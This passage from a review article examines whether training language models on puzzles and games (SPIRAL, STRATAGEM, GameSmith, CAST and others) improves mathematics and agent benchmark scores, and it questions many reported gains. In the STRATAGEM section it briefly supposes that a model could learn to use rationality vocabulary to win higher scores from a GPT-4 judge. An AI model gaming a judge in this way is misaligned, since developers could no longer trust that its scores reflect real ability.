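Reinforcement learning raised the score on the trained puzzles by 16 points and on unfamiliar ones by 4, but lowered the AIME 2024 score by 1.4 points. The large improvement in mathematics had come earlier, from copying solutions that included mathematics. Seven other training variants ended between 45.9% and 58.8% on AIME 2024. Chen and colleagues report good generalization to mathematics in the abstract, but state in the text that they saw no general benefit from puzzles at this size.

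They then repeated the reinforcement learning of Seed1.5-Thinking, a ByteDance model with 200 billion parameters, of which it uses 20 billion at a time. They kept the original data, added 20,000 puzzles, and ran a similar number of updates. Like the revised VPR experiment, this one added puzzles to an existing mixture.

| Seed1.5-Thinking | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 87.5% |
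| AIME 2025 | 74.0% | 75.9% |
| BeyondAIME | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 77.3% | 78.1% |

Chen and colleagues call this almost a "free lunch", since a program can easily generate the puzzles. The four gains average one point, and the largest, on AIME 2025, is just over half a problem. Chen and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each AIME problem, and the revised VPR paper's results for the same number of runs suggest a standard error of about one point for such a difference. All four scores rose, which is encouraging, but none of the gains is convincing by itself.

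The collection also had faults that may have weakened its results. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the checking programs for two kinds of puzzles accepted only one stored solution when others were also valid. It also removed the crosswords, whose grids contained made-up filler letters. A model trained on the original version would sometimes have received no reward for a correct answer. These faults affect only a few of the 36 kinds of puzzles, so correcting them would probably change the overall scores only slightly.

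### Transfer between kinds of problems

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) offer a way to measure transfer that falls between near and far. Their library has over 100 problem generators, grouped into families such as algebra, geometry, logic and games, and a program checks every answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on one family at a time.

To test transfer within a family, Stojanovski and colleagues left one task out of the training and tested the model on it in three runs of 50 problems. Scores rose in all five families, by 11.7 points in algebra and 2.0 in cognition puzzles. The games score rose from 0.0% to 3.3%, or about five right answers in 150. The researchers take this gain in games as a sign that training can create new abilities, but so few successes are weak evidence of how far game skills generalize, even to other games.

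A model trained on games did much better in some of the other families:

| Test family | Untrained | After training on games |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.83% | 45.61% |
| Cognition | 11.62% | 24.71% |
| Geometry | 0.83% | 6.83% |
| Graphs | 19.81% | 22.49% |
| ARC (abstract grid patterns) | 6.49% | 4.26% |

It would be odd if training on games improved algebra more than it improved play on an unseen game. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that skill at satisfying several constraints carries over to algebra. But training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score by 29.1 points, more than training on games did, so the gain from games may not come from anything specific to them. Some of the gain may also come from better formatting. The reward included 0.2 points for correct formatting, which the model learned quickly, and the algebra score counts a correct answer only if it is readable.

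Training in the opposite direction had little effect on the games score, which rose by 0.8 points after algebra training and fell by 0.8 after logic training. Yang and colleagues similarly found that mathematics improved after every kind of training, while puzzles improved mainly after training on puzzles. Both results fit the idea that these models already have mathematical ability that almost any training can bring out, but have to learn puzzle skills through practice.

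For the well-known tests outside the library, Stojanovski and colleagues trained models only on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, not on games. Scores on MATH rose by 9.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and by 1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and scores on GSM8K rose by 0.5 for both. The Llama gain on MATH is about one standard error. Even training on mathematics helped one model far more than the other, so it is risky to generalize from game studies that use only Qwen models.

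Training on games can help a model more than training on mathematics when the test consists of generated problems, such as those in Reasoning Gym. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 text-based games, including puzzles and arcade games, with rewards from the games rather than from solvers. The trained model answered 63.48% of Reasoning Gym problems correctly, more than the untrained model or models trained on mathematics or code. This is strong evidence for transfer beyond the training games, though Reasoning Gym includes a category of games and resembles the training games more than a mathematics exam does.

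### Where the mathematics results agree

The next table sets the main effects on mathematics side by side, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Change in mathematics scores |
|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe alone, against no training (VPR, first version) | AIME 2024 +3.3, MATH-500 slightly down |
| Seven puzzles, against no training (Wong and colleagues) | AIME 2024 +6.7, MATH +0.9, GSM8K −0.8 |
| VPR games mixed with mathematics, against mathematics alone (revised version) | AIME 2024 +3.4, AIME 2025 +0.3, MATH-500 +2.5, GSM8K +1.1 |
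| Puzzles and mathematics mixed, against the same 32B model before (Enigmata) | AIME 2024 −1.4 |
| Puzzles added to a large model's training (Enigmata) | AIME 2024 +0.8, AIME 2025 +1.9 |
| Puzzles after mathematics, against mathematics alone (Yang and colleagues) | MATH-500 −4.0 |
| Puzzles before mathematics, against mathematics alone (Yang and colleagues) | MATH-500 −3.1 |

No study in the table changed an AIME score by more than two problems, and changes on the larger tests ranged from −4.0 to +2.5 points. An 18-point rise on MATH-500 after training on puzzles alone would be the exception, but the table omits it because its baseline was so low. The number of puzzle types doesn't explain the differences, since training on the 36 types in Enigmata produced no better results on mathematics than training on the three games in the revised VPR experiment. The clearest losses occurred when models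 trained on puzzles and mathematics in separate stages. This is a reason to mix them, although the results for the 32-billion-parameter model show that mixing doesn't guarantee a gain.

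## Transfer from Tic-Tac-Toe and other two-player games

Rewards for Sudoku or Minesweeper moves depend on a solver, but in a two-player game the rules alone can supply a reward, because the program only has to recognize who has won. In self-play, one model plays both sides. The winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both sides 0.

The opponent also improves along with the learner. In the SPIRAL experiments, Liu and colleagues had the model play against a copy of itself from 16 updates earlier. The model won 52.3% of the games at update 16 and 50.9% at update 384. Evenly matched games are useful for training because a player that always loses has no successes to learn from. But researchers can't use the win rate in these games to measure progress, so they also need an outside opponent. The model's win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 12.5% to 67.4%.

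### A separate average for each side

SPIRAL trains the model by comparing each result with an average result. A single average across both sides would not work well because it would always be zero, since one side's gain is the other's loss. By the end of training, the side that moved first won 62.4% of the games, so its average return was about +0.25 and the other side's about −0.25. Part of each first-player win therefore came from moving first rather than from good reasoning.

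Liu and colleagues correct for this with role-conditioned advantage estimation. The program keeps a running average b for each game and each role, and updates it after every result R:

b ← 0.95 b + 0.05 R

The advantage is R − b. With the averages above,

- the first player gets +0.75 for a win and −1.25 for a loss;
- the second player gets +1.25 for a win and −0.75 for a loss.

Every response a player writes during a game receives the same advantage, so this is still an outcome reward. Using one advantage for every move matters less here than in a 40-move Sudoku, because a Tic-Tac-Toe player makes at most five moves.

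Without the separate averages, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, often just the name of a move, and its average mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. The paper gives three different times for the collapse: within 100 updates, around update 150 and after update 200. Liu and colleagues attribute it to random variation in the updates, which the separate averages reduce. The self-play method in *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also computes a separate average for each role.

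### What SPIRAL gained on benchmarks

SPIRAL uses Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a poker game with only a jack, a queen and a king) and Simple Negotiation (in which two players trade resources that each values differently). Training lasts 400 updates. Six of the eight benchmarks test mathematics or quantitative problem-solving: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The other two are GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

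Liu and colleagues also trained each model to copy 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. The table gives the average score over the eight benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Copying expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
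| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play raised the average for all five models. Octothinker, a Llama-based model without instruction training, gained 8.0 points, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen models. Three training runs of Qwen3-4B-Base with different random seeds averaged 44.5 with a spread of only 0.5, so a lucky run doesn't explain its gain.

Copying accounted for 5.7 of Qwen3-4B-Base's 10.5-point gain and 6.6 of Qwen3-8B-Base's 10.1-point gain, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on self-play. Doubling the number of copied games left the 4B model at 39.7, so the remaining gap isn't simply due to a shortage of examples. But copying also passes on the way the teacher, Qwen3-32B, reasons, and that model had already been trained extensively in reasoning.

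Self-play had a clearer advantage over copying on larger versions of the games, such as Tic-Tac-Toe on a five-by-five board. The average win rate on these larger versions was 11.0% for the untrained 4B model, 18.4% after copying and 36.1% after self-play. On the original games, the average was 39.1% after copying and 47.1% after self-play, so the win rate of the model that learned by copying fell much more on the larger versions.

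### Training against a fixed opponent

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker against opponents that did not learn.

| Opponent in Kuhn Poker | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Itself | 43.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 29.6 |
| No training | 34.0 |

The model did learn to beat Gemini, with its win rate rising from 0% at update 16 to 62.5% at update 384. Liu and colleagues conclude that it exploited the opponent's fixed weaknesses, whereas self-play kept forcing it to improve. The main text reports smaller gains from training against fixed opponents, but the full results show that reasoning scores fell slightly after training against Gemini and fell further after training against Mistral.

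As with the weak Tic-Tac-Toe oracle, practice with a game and its answer format was not enough to raise benchmark scores. Learning the format could still have helped in self-play, because training against a fixed opponent may have done harm that hid the benefit. The model trained against Mistral lost 9.4 points on MATH-500.

### Why models without instruction training gain most

The three base models in the SPIRAL experiments gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, gained 1.4. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Its eight scores average 74.3 before training and 75.3 after, but the paper prints different averages.

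The MARSHAL results are similar. MARSHAL started from the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B and trained it on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 60.74 to between 61.38 and 63.54, with the highest score after training on Tic-Tac-Toe alone. Nearly three-quarters of the Tic-Tac-Toe gain came from two tests, AQUA and AMC 2023. Before game training, the model scored 39.8% alone on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, but 80.7% when several copies debated the answer. This large gap suggests that many of its solo answers were unreadable or unfinished.

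Learning to finish an answer probably also explains part of the larger gains in base models. Before training, the average SPIRAL game lasted 1.69 moves. Winning Tic-Tac-Toe takes at least five, so many games must have ended with an illegal or unreadable reply. The second player won 57.3% of games, as expected if the first player usually made the first such error. By update 128, games lasted 7.63 moves, and the reasoning before each move had shrunk from 4,061 tokens to 1,609. A model that reasons more briefly and reliably states an answer will also score higher on a benchmark with a length limit.

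Self-play may also have brought out mathematical ability that the base models already had. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0 on the same eight benchmarks, only 1.5 points more than self-play without them. Three simple games probably did not teach the model almost as much new mathematics as those problems did.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in self-play where one model writes coding problems and then solves them. The trained models solved more test problems than their base models when given few attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the base models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that this training makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably without extending them. They studied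 only two models and no games, so the same may not hold for SPIRAL.

Testing self-play on a model that has already learned to answer mathematics problems gives a better estimate of what games add. Self-play after mathematics training raised the average from 46.0 to 48.1, while self-play before it gave an average of 46.5. The 2.1-point gain is close to the gains of instruction-trained models, but Liu and colleagues did not compare it with using the same extra computation for more mathematics training.

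### Rewarding reasoning that might transfer

A player can win at poker with a rule such as "king beats queen", which is no help in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that plain self-play reinforces such habits as strongly as general methods like listing cases and comparing expected values. They use the same three games as SPIRAL but change the advantage to

game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ.

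Here φ measures how general the reasoning is, and ψ measures whether it develops over the game. For φ, GPT-4 rates the use of abstract concepts, clear structure and general principles at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. For ψ, it rates whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions, at −1, 0 or +1 each. φ and ψ are weighted averages of these ratings. To save money, GPT-4 rates only a sample of the games, and the others get the average score.

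For the first player in the earlier example, the results would be as follows:

| Reasoning, according to the judge | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| General and developing (φ = 1, ψ = 1) | +0.95 | −1.05 |
| General but static (φ = 1, ψ = 0) | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| Tied to the game and static (φ = 0, ψ = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Tied to the game and deteriorating (φ = 0, ψ = −1) | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The score φ gives general reasoning a larger reward after a win and a larger penalty after a loss, but gives game-specific reasoning no penalty after a loss. It therefore favors general reasoning only if that reasoning wins more often than usual. In contrast, ψ directly rewards a style of writing, regardless of the game's result.

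Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, Feng and colleagues compared their method with their own rerun of SPIRAL. Averaging their scores over SPIRAL's eight benchmarks gives:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| SPIRAL, rerun | 37.5 |
| STRATAGEM without ψ | 40.8 |
| STRATAGEM | 43.3 |

STRATAGEM scores 5.8 points higher than the rerun of SPIRAL but below the 44.5 that Liu and colleagues report for SPIRAL. The two papers' test settings differ, so the published figures aren't directly comparable, but the rerun may understate SPIRAL's performance. About two-thirds of the 5.8-point lead comes from the two AIME exams and AMC 2023, where STRATAGEM solved 11 more of the 100 problems. Its 3.9-point lead on MMLU-Pro, a much larger test, is stronger evidence that it improves on the rerun.

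The ablation suggests that both scores help, but the evidence for ψ comes from even fewer problems. Adding ψ improved results on eight of nine benchmarks. It produced six more correct answers on the AIME and AMC, and the gains elsewhere were all below 1.5 points. Feng and colleagues also tried five weights for ψ, which gave benchmark averages from 38.9 to 43.3. They chose the best weight using the same benchmarks on which they report the final model, so its reported average is probably somewhat too high.

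Using GPT-4 as a judge gives up some of the verifiability that makes games attractive for training. A program can still check who won, but no fixed rules can check whether reasoning is "general". The model may learn to write about rationality and expected value because the judge gives these terms higher scores. The formula limits this risk, since a perfect ψ adds only 0.2 and φ has no effect without a game result. The judge costs only about $100 per training run, but repeating the experiment exactly requires the same version of GPT-4.

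Feng and colleagues tested the judge by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash rescore about 200 games. The three models agreed well, with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, between 0.61 and 0.71. Five human annotators also rated STRATAGEM's reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's, at 4.06 against 3.24 on a five-point scale, though a model trained to score well on abstraction would be expected to get high ratings for it. These results show that other models and people recognize the same style as the judge, but not that the style causes transfer.

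### One game or three

Both teams also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each game separately.

| Games | SPIRAL | STRATAGEM |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Negotiation | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 41.3 | 40.7 |
| Kuhn Poker | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker | 41.3 | not tested |
| All three | 44.5 | 43.3 |

The ranking is the same in SPIRAL and STRATAGEM, and training on all three games beats training on any one of them. But the lead over Kuhn Poker alone is only 1.1 points in SPIRAL and 1.3 in STRATAGEM, and adding Tic-Tac-Toe to Kuhn Poker lowered SPIRAL's average by 2.1 points. If variety were the main cause of the gain, training on two games should have produced a higher average than training on one.

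The Tic-Tac-Toe result in SPIRAL may also be noisier than the rest. Liu and colleagues say they average 32 attempts at each AIME and AMC problem, but the Tic-Tac-Toe model's scores on these three exams (10.0%, 13.3% and 55.0%) all correspond to whole numbers of solved problems. That would be an unlikely coincidence after 32 attempts, so the scores probably come from a single attempt at each problem.

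### Generating new games

Three games are too few for a good test of variety. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses language models to write more. It turns the three SPIRAL games into templates for placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards and trading resources. Fixed code in each template assigns the rewards and controls what each player sees. One model invents the rules of a new game, and another fills in only the functions specific to that game, such as the test for a winner.

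A program that runs without errors may still implement the wrong game. Li and colleagues therefore have a model from a different family write a second version from the same rules, without seeing the first. They play both versions with identical moves and reject the game if the outcomes ever differ. To test the checks, they planted 30 faults in the three original games, and the checks caught all of them. Only the comparison between versions caught a reversed winner, because a game that consistently rewards the loser still runs normally and its rewards still add up to zero.

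The result was 26 new games. In one, the player who completes a line loses. In another, the winning hand is the one whose card values have the highest sum modulo a fixed number. With changes to rules, board sizes and notation, the collection has 336 variants.

SPIRAL's running averages are unreliable with so many variants, because each variant comes up too rarely. Li and colleagues instead play each sampled variant five times and average two estimates of the usual result. One is the average of the other four plays from the same side, and the other is a prediction based on the rules and board size, learned from the whole collection. If the other four plays average +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the combined estimate is +0.3. The program also subtracts a small amount for how favorable the current position is, so a player gets less credit for winning from a strong position.

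Before self-play, the models copy games by Qwen3-32B. The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Material | After copying the teacher | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three SPIRAL games | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| GameSmith games | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Reasoning problems without games | 60.8 | not tested |

The untrained model scored 45.5, so copying accounts for 17.0 points of GameSmith's 19.4-point gain, and self-play adds only 2.4. Copying the teacher's solutions to non-game problems worked almost as well, so most of the improvement probably comes from the teacher's reasoning, whatever the task. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from the copied games and kept only the moves, the average fell to 28.8, far below the untrained model's score.

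Self-play added 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.9 for Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 and 0.3 for GLM-4-9B-0414. With SPIRAL's running averages on the same games, the Mistral and GLM models got slightly worse during self-play.

Six of the 13 benchmarks are BBH puzzles about ordering, truth-telling, shapes and tracking positions. They account for nearly two-thirds of what Qwen3-4B-Base gained from copying, so much of this transfer is to tasks fairly similar to the games. Scores at that stage rose by 13.2 points in mathematics and 6.7 points on the knowledge tests.

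GameSmith provides the best evidence that variety helps. With the number of copied games held constant, the average rose from 59.1 with four families of related games to 63.5 with 23. The largest gain came between four and eight families. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random selections of families, so a lucky choice of games probably doesn't explain the result. Adding more copied games from all the families had little effect beyond about 1,000. These experiments varied the games only in copying, so they don't show whether variety helps in self-play.

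The content of the new games may matter as well as their number. Copying the GameSmith games gave Qwen3-4B-Base a mathematics score 6.1 points higher than copying the three SPIRAL games did, but a score on the logic puzzles 2.1 points lower. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new games require arithmetic, while the original three rarely do.

### Several games in one task

*GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies how a model practices several games together. It likens mathematics training to formal education and games to informal learning through experience. The games are Tic-Tac-Toe, a social word game called Who's the Spy, and matrix games, in which players choose actions from a table of payoffs. In Tic-Tac-Toe and Who's the Spy, the opponent is a fixed Qwen3-14B model, so this isn't self-play.

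When training mixes separate tasks, a model can earn a high total reward by mastering some and neglecting others. Lyu and colleagues instead join several tasks into one episode, for example a mathematics problem followed by a matrix game. The model gets the full reward only if it succeeds at all of them, and a smaller reward for partial success. They call this nested training and test it on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The averages below cover two knowledge tests (MMLU and MMLU-Pro), the sentence-writing test CommonGen, and SocialIQA, which asks about social situations.

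| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 38.3 | 52.5 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe only | 35.0 | 56.3 |
| Mathematics and three games, mixed | 41.7 | 53.9 |
| Mathematics and three games, nested | 42.4 | 55.8 |

The paper gives 42.00 as the 7B model's average after mathematics training, but the four scores listed beside it average 52.5. The gain from adding nested games is therefore 3.3 points, not the 13.8 that the introduction implies. The untrained 7B model averages 53.4, so mathematics training alone slightly lowered its score.

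Nested training beat mixing at both model sizes, but its lead for the smaller model shrank from 6.9 points with one game to 0.7 with three. About 80% of the smaller model's gain over mathematics training came from CommonGen, a test in which GPT-4o judges the sentences. Who's the Spy, where players must describe words, probably prepares a model well for this test.

Training on more games had mixed effects. Expanding the nested training set from one game to three raised the average score by 2.0 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger one, but the 7B model did best after training on Tic-Tac-Toe alone. Since this training used a fixed opponent, the results also show that fixed-opponent training can raise some general scores, unlike in SPIRAL's poker experiment.

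However, training on Tic-Tac-Toe lowered the 7B model's MATH-500 score from 54.6% to 49.8%. The smaller model reached 43.2% after mathematics training alone, but only 22.2% when the training also included three nested games.

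## Transfer to agent benchmarks

Mathematics exams test single replies, so they cannot show whether a model has become better at acting over many turns. Yuan et al. and Wang, Zhang et al. therefore also tested their game-trained models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

### What chores and shopping share with the games

In ALFWorld, the agent might have to heat an object and put it on a table. It acts through short commands such as "go to", "open" and "take", and it can hold only one object at a time. In WebShop, the agent searches for products, clicks on them, chooses options such as a color, and ends the episode by clicking "buy now".

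In both tasks, as in the games, the agent receives a text description each turn, replies with one action in a fixed format and has a limited number of turns. The CAST experiments use the same agent program for the games and the two benchmarks. A closed cupboard hides its contents, as a covered Minesweeper cell does, and the agent can't undo a purchase, just as it can't free a box from a corner in Sokoban.

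The agent benchmarks require quite different knowledge from the games. The rules of Sokoban contain everything a player needs to know, whereas finding an egg in ALFWorld is easier with the everyday knowledge that people keep eggs in the fridge. A WebShop agent also has to interpret a request in everyday language and come up with its own search terms. Mistakes matter less in ALFWorld than in most of the games, since going to the wrong place wastes only a few turns.

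### Small gains on household tasks

In the first version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on games and then gave it 134 ALFWorld tasks, with a limit of 30 steps. The success rate rose from 24.22% to between 25.62% and 28.61%, depending on the game, which is two to six more completed tasks. They averaged three runs, so the difference has a standard error of up to three points, and even the largest gain could be due to chance.

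In the revised version, they tested Qwen3-4B-Base and the three models trained from it on mathematics, with or without games.

| Training (revised version) | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34% | 8.33% | 0.93% |
| Mathematics only | 11.64% | 21.79% | 0.47% |
| Mathematics and outcome-rewarded games | 11.04% | 32.76% | 0.60% |
| Mathematics and VPR games | 16.12% | 42.01% | 1.33% |

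Training on mathematics problems raised ALFWorld success by ten points, even though the problems, unlike ALFWorld tasks, involve no rooms or objects. As with the exam scores, much of this gain probably came from learning to finish replies and follow instructions. Adding games with outcome rewards made no further difference, while adding games with VPR raised success by another 4.5 points, or six tasks. This gain is about 2.7 times the standard error from variation between test runs, but it comes from a single training run.

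The best of these models completed fewer household tasks than the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B in the first version, which completed 24.22% before any training on games. The test settings may differ between the versions, but ordinary instruction training seems to have helped more with these tasks than training on games did.

### A better shopping score with almost no correct orders

WebShop scores each episode by the share of requirements (features, options and price limit) that the purchased product meets, with a deduction if it is the wrong kind of product. An episode without a purchase scores zero, and only a full score counts as success.

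In the first version, training on games raised the WebShop score by 3 to 7 points, but the success rate rose only from 1.40% to at most 2.20%, or from 7 to 11 of 500 requests. In the revised version, the model trained with VPR games scored 42.01%, nearly twice the mathematics-only model's score, but filled only about seven of the 500 requests correctly.

Suppose a customer wants a table that is solid wood, easy to clean, walnut and under $260. An agent that buys a brown table meeting the other three requirements scores 75% and fails the task. If every purchase scored 75%, the mathematics-only model would have bought something in 29% of its episodes and the VPR model in 56%. So the score could nearly double because the agent completed more purchases, even if it chose products no better than before.

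The VPR model may also have found better products but bought them without selecting the right color or size. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often each model bought something and how well those purchases scored. A higher partial score is useful to a developer who plans to train the model further, but less useful to a customer who receives the wrong size.

### Solver rewards and transfer in CAST

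Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested their models, each trained on one game, on ALFWorld and WebShop without further training. Before training on any game, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 completed 30.2% of the ALFWorld tasks and 18.8% of the WebShop requests. The table gives success rates in percent after training on each game. Of the methods in the table, only CAST and GiGPO assign credit to individual moves.

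| Benchmark and training game | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO | GiGPO | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, after Sokoban | 31.5 | 34.2 | 37.3 | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| ALFWorld, after Minesweeper | 22.3 | 22.0 | 35.2 | 24.9 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld, after Rush Hour | 27.9 | 40.0 | 18.6 | 32.1 | 41.4 |
| ALFWorld, average | 27.2 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 37.9 |
| WebShop, after Sokoban | 20.4 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 17.2 | 23.2 |
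| WebShop, after Minesweeper | 14.0 | 13.1 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 25.1 |
| WebShop, after Rush Hour | 18.0 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 16.4 | 19.7 |
| WebShop, average | 17.5 | 17.3 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 22.7 |

All six CAST results are higher than the untrained model's, but 13 of the 24 results for the other four methods are lower. On average, those four methods didn't change ALFWorld success and lowered WebShop success by about 1.5 points. Practising the games was therefore not enough to make a better agent. All the models practised giving one action per turn in the same format, so familiarity with the format can't explain CAST's lead.

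Skill at the training game does not explain the differences either. GSPO produced the weakest of the trained Rush Hour players, but that model completed 40.0% of the ALFWorld tasks. GRPO produced a much stronger player that completed fewer ALFWorld tasks than the untrained model did.

These erratic results suggest that transfer varies a lot between training runs, even though each figure is already an average over three runs. The 12 ALFWorld results for the other methods have a standard deviation of 6.9 points. If all of this variation were due to chance, an average over three games would typically vary by about 4 points, and CAST's lead of 7.8 points over the mean of the other methods would be about twice that. On WebShop, the same estimate puts CAST's lead at 3.5 times the typical variation. These estimates probably overstate the chance variation, because they count any real differences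 between games and methods as noise.

One WebShop request in the paper is for a walnut sofa table. The untrained model chose a brown one after a single search because it interpreted a tip in its instructions as forbidding searches by color. The Sokoban-trained model mentioned the same tip, but after opening an unsuitable product it searched again, this time for walnut, and bought a table with the walnut option selected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues connect this with the planning habits that Sokoban requires. The behavior resembles checking a push before making it, but a single chosen example cannot show how often the model does this, and part of the difference comes from how strictly each model interpreted the tip.

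The untrained model's 18.8% on WebShop is far above the 1.40% that Qwen3-4B scored in the first version of the VPR paper. Scores from the two papers are not comparable, because the models are different releases of the same size and the prompts and response limits probably differ. In both papers, however, training on games improved ALFWorld scores more with solver rewards than with outcome rewards.

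### Training on Sokoban and Tetris

The preprint *LMGAME-BENCH* includes an earlier experiment with outcome-based rewards. Hu and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either six-by-six Sokoban rooms with one box or a four-by-four version of Tetris without rotation. The model could plan up to five moves in one reply. They chose between two checkpoints by performance on the training game, not by how well each one transferred.

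The tests included Blocksworld, a planning task in which the agent moves three numbered blocks one at a time until they match a goal arrangement. A program presented each of the 156 problems as sentences, lists of numbers and drawings on a grid. In the BIRD benchmark, the model turns a question into a database query.

| Success rate | Untrained | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, six-by-six | 11.3% | 24.2% | 13.3% |
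| Sokoban, eight-by-eight | 5.9% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| Tetris, one block type | 9.0% | 17.6% | 49.5% |
| Tetris, two block types | 4.7% | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Blocksworld in sentences | 64.7% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| Blocksworld as lists | 17.9% | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| Blocksworld on a grid | 9.0% | 29.5% | 15.2% |
| WebShop | 7.0% | 19.1% | 13.4% |
| GSM8K, one attempt | 89.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| BIRD | 25.0% | 17.5% | 19.8% |

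Sokoban training more than tripled success on Blocksworld grids but had no effect when the same problems were written as sentences. If the model had become better at planning moves, it should have improved on the sentence version too. The gain seems to come largely from better reading of a grid of symbols and tracking of how it changes, which Sokoban and the Blocksworld grids both require.

The model did not improve at arithmetic word problems, even when it could try again after being told that its answer was wrong. It got worse at database queries, answering about 45 of 256 questions correctly after Sokoban training, down from 64, a drop of about two standard errors. Hu and colleagues describe these results as a lack of transfer to mathematics and code, but the model may have become worse at code. During training, replies were cut off at 400 tokens and the model was told to use fewer than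 100 words, which may have taught it to write too little for a complicated query.

Another model, trained on equal parts of Sokoban and GSM8K, improved at both, though less on each than a model trained on that task alone. For the first 100 updates, this model kept up with the GSM8K-only model on arithmetic, despite seeing half as many arithmetic problems.

### When the instruction to reason lowers the score

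The WebShop gain differs when the prompt changes. In the main experiment, the model had to write its reasoning between two tags before each action. Hu and colleagues also trained and tested models without this requirement.

| Training | WebShop, reasoning required | WebShop, action only | Blocksworld grid, reasoning required | Blocksworld grid, action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 37.9% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
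| Sokoban, reasoning required | 19.1% | 41.8% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| Sokoban, action only | 10.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% | 13.5% |

Dropping the reasoning raised the untrained model's WebShop success by 30.9 points, compared with 12.1 points from Sokoban training. When each model is tested in its best format, Sokoban training adds only 5.9 points. That is about 1.4 standard errors for 256 test tasks, so the evidence for a gain in shopping skill is weak. Much of the original gain may have come from learning to handle a format that had hurt the model's performance.

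The evidence for transfer is stronger on Blocksworld than on WebShop. In their conference slides for *LMGAME-BENCH*, Hu and colleagues argue that the model learned more than the format, because game-trained models beat the untrained model in either format on Blocksworld grids. The best trained result there is 29.5%, compared with 12.8% for the untrained model without reasoning. Neither format seems to have hurt the untrained model as much as requiring reasoning did on WebShop.

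The same research group at the University of California, San Diego, later rebuilt its training system as GRL (Game Reinforcement Learning). Google's *GRL* (2025), the team's post on Google's open-source blog, reports preliminary results for the same model and two games. Scores rose by 2% to 56% on variants of the training games, 3% to 7% on Blocksworld and about 6% on WebShop. The team calls the WebShop results "positive but unstable". The Blocksworld and WebShop gains are smaller than the best ones in the preprint, but the post doesn't give enough detail about the tests to explain why.

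### Losing skills in other environments

Training on one agent task can also make a model worse at others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, January 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sokoban, WebShop, ALFWorld or SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and tested it on the other three, repeating each experiment with three random seeds. In preliminary experiments, scores on the other environments fell as the score on the training environment rose. The practical question was therefore which training lowers the other scores least.

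Training on Sokoban preserved or improved performance on other tasks better than training on ALFWorld did. It also prepared the model better for SciWorld, which is surprising because SciWorld involves the same sort of object handling as ALFWorld, with more actions and more complicated tasks.

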